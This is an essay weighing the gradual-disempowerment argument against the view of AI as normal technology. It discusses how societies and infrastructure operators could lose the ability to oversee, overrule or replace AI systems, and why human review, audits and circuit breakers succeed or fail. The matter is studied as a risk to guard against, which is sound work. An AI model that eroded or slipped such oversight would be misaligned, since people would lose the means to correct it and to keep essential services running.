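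Institutions can weaken in this way without a hostile AI or a single bad decision. The process resembles the drift Rasmussen described inside organisations, but it occurs across a whole society, so testing one model at a time would not detect it. Suppose a ministry uses AI to draft a regulation, companies use AI to write their objections, and the ministry uses AI again to summarise them. Every model could pass a test of accuracy even though hardly anyone had read the arguments. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly finds no single agent or defining event in this kind of risk, and concludes that much of the work of managing it has to happen downstream of the models.

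Pensioners are a difficult case for the argument. They do little paid work, yet democratic governments try hard to please them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and that the state still needs those workers. Nobody knows whether voting rights would be as secure if almost everyone did as little paid work as pensioners do. The early steps of the argument are plausible, but the last one, a permanent loss of influence, goes well beyond any historical evidence.

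### The case for AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor take a much calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to major technologies such as electricity or the internet. They distinguish inventing an AI method from building products with it, and both from the slower changes in habits, workplaces and laws that make the products useful. Electricity did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it.

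They expect AI to take decades too, especially where mistakes are costly. They also expect people to stay in control, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be profitable. More and more jobs would consist of supervising AI, much as many factory workers now supervise machines. Regulators would step in where the market failed. The self-driving car company Cruise, for example, took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

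They prefer policies that build resilience and would help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and support for a free press. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers, because those developers would gain too much power.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about inequality, concentrated power and the decline of democracy, although they think these dangers are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. The two sides disagree mainly about how fast AI will replace people and whether people will stay in charge as it does.

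### How fast AI replaces people

Early figures on AI use support Narayanan and Kapoor. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reports that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after those models came out. About 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both figures are now old, and the first mostly shows that people rarely change a default setting.

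In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson reviewed the American economy in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He found average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and pay even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). This is good evidence that there had been no sudden mass unemployment by then, but it is weak evidence about labour's share of income, which can fall while nearly everyone has a job. A falling share would not prove that AI was replacing people either, since an investment boom can raise profits faster than pay. To tell these causes apart, economists would need to compare industries that use AI heavily with similar ones that do not.

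The evidence on capabilities supports Narayanan and Kapoor less well. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since out-persuaded elite debaters, mainly by writing more in the time available. The prediction may still hold, because changing someone's view of a policy is different from getting them to act against their own interests. But the result seems to count against their other argument, that human slowness matters in few real tasks.

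They have also named self-improving AI as the development most likely to prove them wrong. The 2025 guide concedes this in a footnote, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is such a break with the past. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. This shows that those agents could not run a research project alone, but not how much they speed up human researchers. AI could greatly accelerate its own development without ever writing a good paper unaided.

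Slow adoption would not refute Kulveit and colleagues, because their scenario is gradual and could still happen if a society took 30 years to hand over its decisions. Time helps only if institutions use it, and Narayanan and Kapoor have become less optimistic that they will. In their 2026 reply to Thompson, they admit that the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking that resilience requires, after decades in which more and more people gained the power to block decisions. They also point out that an attacker can use a new capability without first making the slow changes that a company must. By November, Kapoor and colleagues were describing institutions as an important source of stability but one that needs serious reform, and they called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

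### Whether people stay in charge

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people out of decision-making, because a company that checks every AI decision will be slower than one that doesn't and may lose customers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the company that skips the checks to lose customers instead. Either could happen, depending on who notices the AI's mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast self-driving cars with social media. When a self-driving car crashes, everyone can see what went wrong and who made the car, so its maker is under pressure to be careful. Social media companies have faced much less pressure, because researchers still disagree about how much harm their algorithms do. A gradual loss of influence looks far more like the social media case, because people may not notice it. For example, a citizen may never find out that an AI system handled her complaint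 and no official read it.

Their essay also excludes military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. That is reasonable when the subject is ordinary businesses, but it leaves out one of the strongest parts of the opposing case. Governments that fear their rivals have a reason to automate their forces even if the technology is unreliable, and unlike businesses, they have no customers who can punish them for it.

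Civilian government offers some evidence that people can still correct a machine. From 2015, an Australian scheme later known as Robodebt wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients because its software spread their annual income evenly over the year. The software was much simpler than today's AI, and the government had removed most of the human checking. Victims, lawyers and journalists took until 2019 to force the government to abandon the method, and later forced it to repay the money. The correction came mostly from outside the department and worked because courts and newspapers did not depend on the same software.

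In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that even very advanced AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, governments will still employ officials. But a department could keep its senior officials and lose the junior ones who hear from the public and are learning the job.

People may also resist before they lose their influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out protest, conflict and changes of mind. The history of nuclear power gives this objection some support. Narayanan and Kapoor note that accidents provoked a backlash that severely limited its use in many countries.

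Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken resistance by letting a government predict and prevent unrest, or by making it harder for people to agree on what is happening. Jedlička is right that they treat resistance too briefly, since their paper gives no way to estimate when it would succeed. A backlash is most likely after a visible disaster, which their scenario may not include.

### Losing the fallback in critical infrastructure

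Power grids, water supplies and transport networks show how people can lose control without anyone intending it. Operators already use AI to balance the load on power grids, detect unusual behaviour, coordinate traffic and predict disruption, according to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*. OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things* adds that some operators recently began using groups of AI agents to support decisions. Private companies own or operate about 80% of American critical infrastructure, so commercial pressure affects most of it.

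In their December 2026 paper, Pendleton and colleagues compare giving AI control of utilities' systems with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting those systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The stakes are higher with AI in control. A faulty model at a bank might cause a needless fraud alert, but one at a utility could cut off power or water.

People who can do the work by hand are the fallback most at risk. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace staff gradually, which leaves fewer chances to intervene in an emergency or to reverse course later. Suppose a power company needs 10 trained operators to run its grid manually and employs 12. It installs an AI system that works well, so it stops replacing the 2 operators who retire each year. After two years it has 8 and can no longer run the grid without the AI, even though the AI has never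 failed and would have passed a test on any day of those two years.

The loss can begin before the AI arrives. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. A student who expects AI to run the grid in ten years has little reason to train as an operator, and the grid company has little reason to pay for the training. The resulting shortage of operators makes automation look necessary.

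AI also depends on the infrastructure it helps to run, because data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications. If a grid operator needed a distant data centre to restart the grid after a blackout, and the blackout had also cut that data centre's power, neither could restart without the other. A generator at the data centre would help, but only if the telephone network still worked. The danger grows when many operators use the same few suppliers. Pendleton and colleagues warned in 2024 about dependence on a handful of cloud companies, and several large outages have since confirmed the risk.

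They want infrastructure operators and governments to apply to AI the practices that already reduce the risks of putting new digital technology into critical systems. They want this done now, while AI companies are investing heavily and operators can still change their designs cheaply. This is sensible because a manual control costs much less to keep than to reinstall. In the example, the company could keep its fallback by employing two more people than it needs from day to day. But a competitor that didn't employ them would have lower costs, so any rule requiring this would probably have to apply to every company.

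### Limits, human review and audits

A law could forbid AI to make certain decisions alone, such as cutting off someone's benefits or disconnecting a hospital from the grid. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest limits on whether AI systems may own assets, and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it, and countries without one may grow richer and more powerful. The limits could still be worthwhile because a delay of several years would give people time to build something better.

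Many such laws would require a person to approve each decision. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of this, because checking everything removes most of the benefit of automation. Either reviewers start approving decisions without really checking them, or organisations that do check lose to less careful competitors.

Experiments suggest their concern is justified. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Cologne published a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from AI. Even among the most experienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% when the suggestion was right to 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, it fell from 80% to 20%.

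Reviewers do better when they have time and can test an AI's answer themselves, but careful review may not keep up with AI output. Anthropic's model, for example, found software flaws much faster than people could check them.

Reviewers may catch more errors if they check fewer decisions. As an invented example, suppose an AI system makes 10,000 benefit decisions a week, 100 of them wrong, and ten officials each have 35 hours to check them. If they check every decision, they have about two minutes for each. If they catch one error in five at that speed, they find 20. If they check only the 1,000 riskiest decisions, they have 21 minutes for each. If those decisions include 60 of the errors and the officials catch four in five, they find 48. This method fails if the department misjudges which decisions are riskiest. Checking a few randomly chosen cases each week would show whether it had.

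The supply of good reviewers may also shrink. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* describes Subramanyam Sahoo's argument that people delegate more because they are less efficient than AI, and that their abilities then decline until they can hardly resist. In the Cologne experiment, the least experienced radiologists trusted wrong suggestions most. A hospital that let AI do the routine readings could end up with fewer experienced people to catch the AI's mistakes.

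Narayanan and Kapoor prefer controls that do not need a person at every step. An auditor can test a system before use and at intervals afterwards. A circuit breaker can stop the system automatically when a reading passes a safe limit, and engineers can limit its access to the equipment it needs. On a power grid, for example, AI could move small loads by itself but need an operator's permission to disconnect a town. These controls protect well against the failure of one system but less well against the combined effect of thousands of systems that all work properly. An auditor would therefore also have to check whether the organisation could still manage without the AI.

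Incident reports have a similar gap. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it contains mainly what journalists found interesting. A legal duty to report failures would produce better data, but people may gradually lose influence without any incident to report. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments to track the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, AI's share of GDP, and how complicated laws have become. The first measure would be easy to get wrong, because a manager who signs whatever the AI recommends would count as a human decision-maker.

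A more revealing measure would be whether people can still overrule the AI when they should. A low rate of disagreement could mean the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking. A department could test its reviewers by slipping known errors into the work they check, much as airports test security staff by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. The power company could switch off its AI on a quiet Sunday every few months and have its operators run the grid by hand. If they couldn't, the company would still have time to train more operators.
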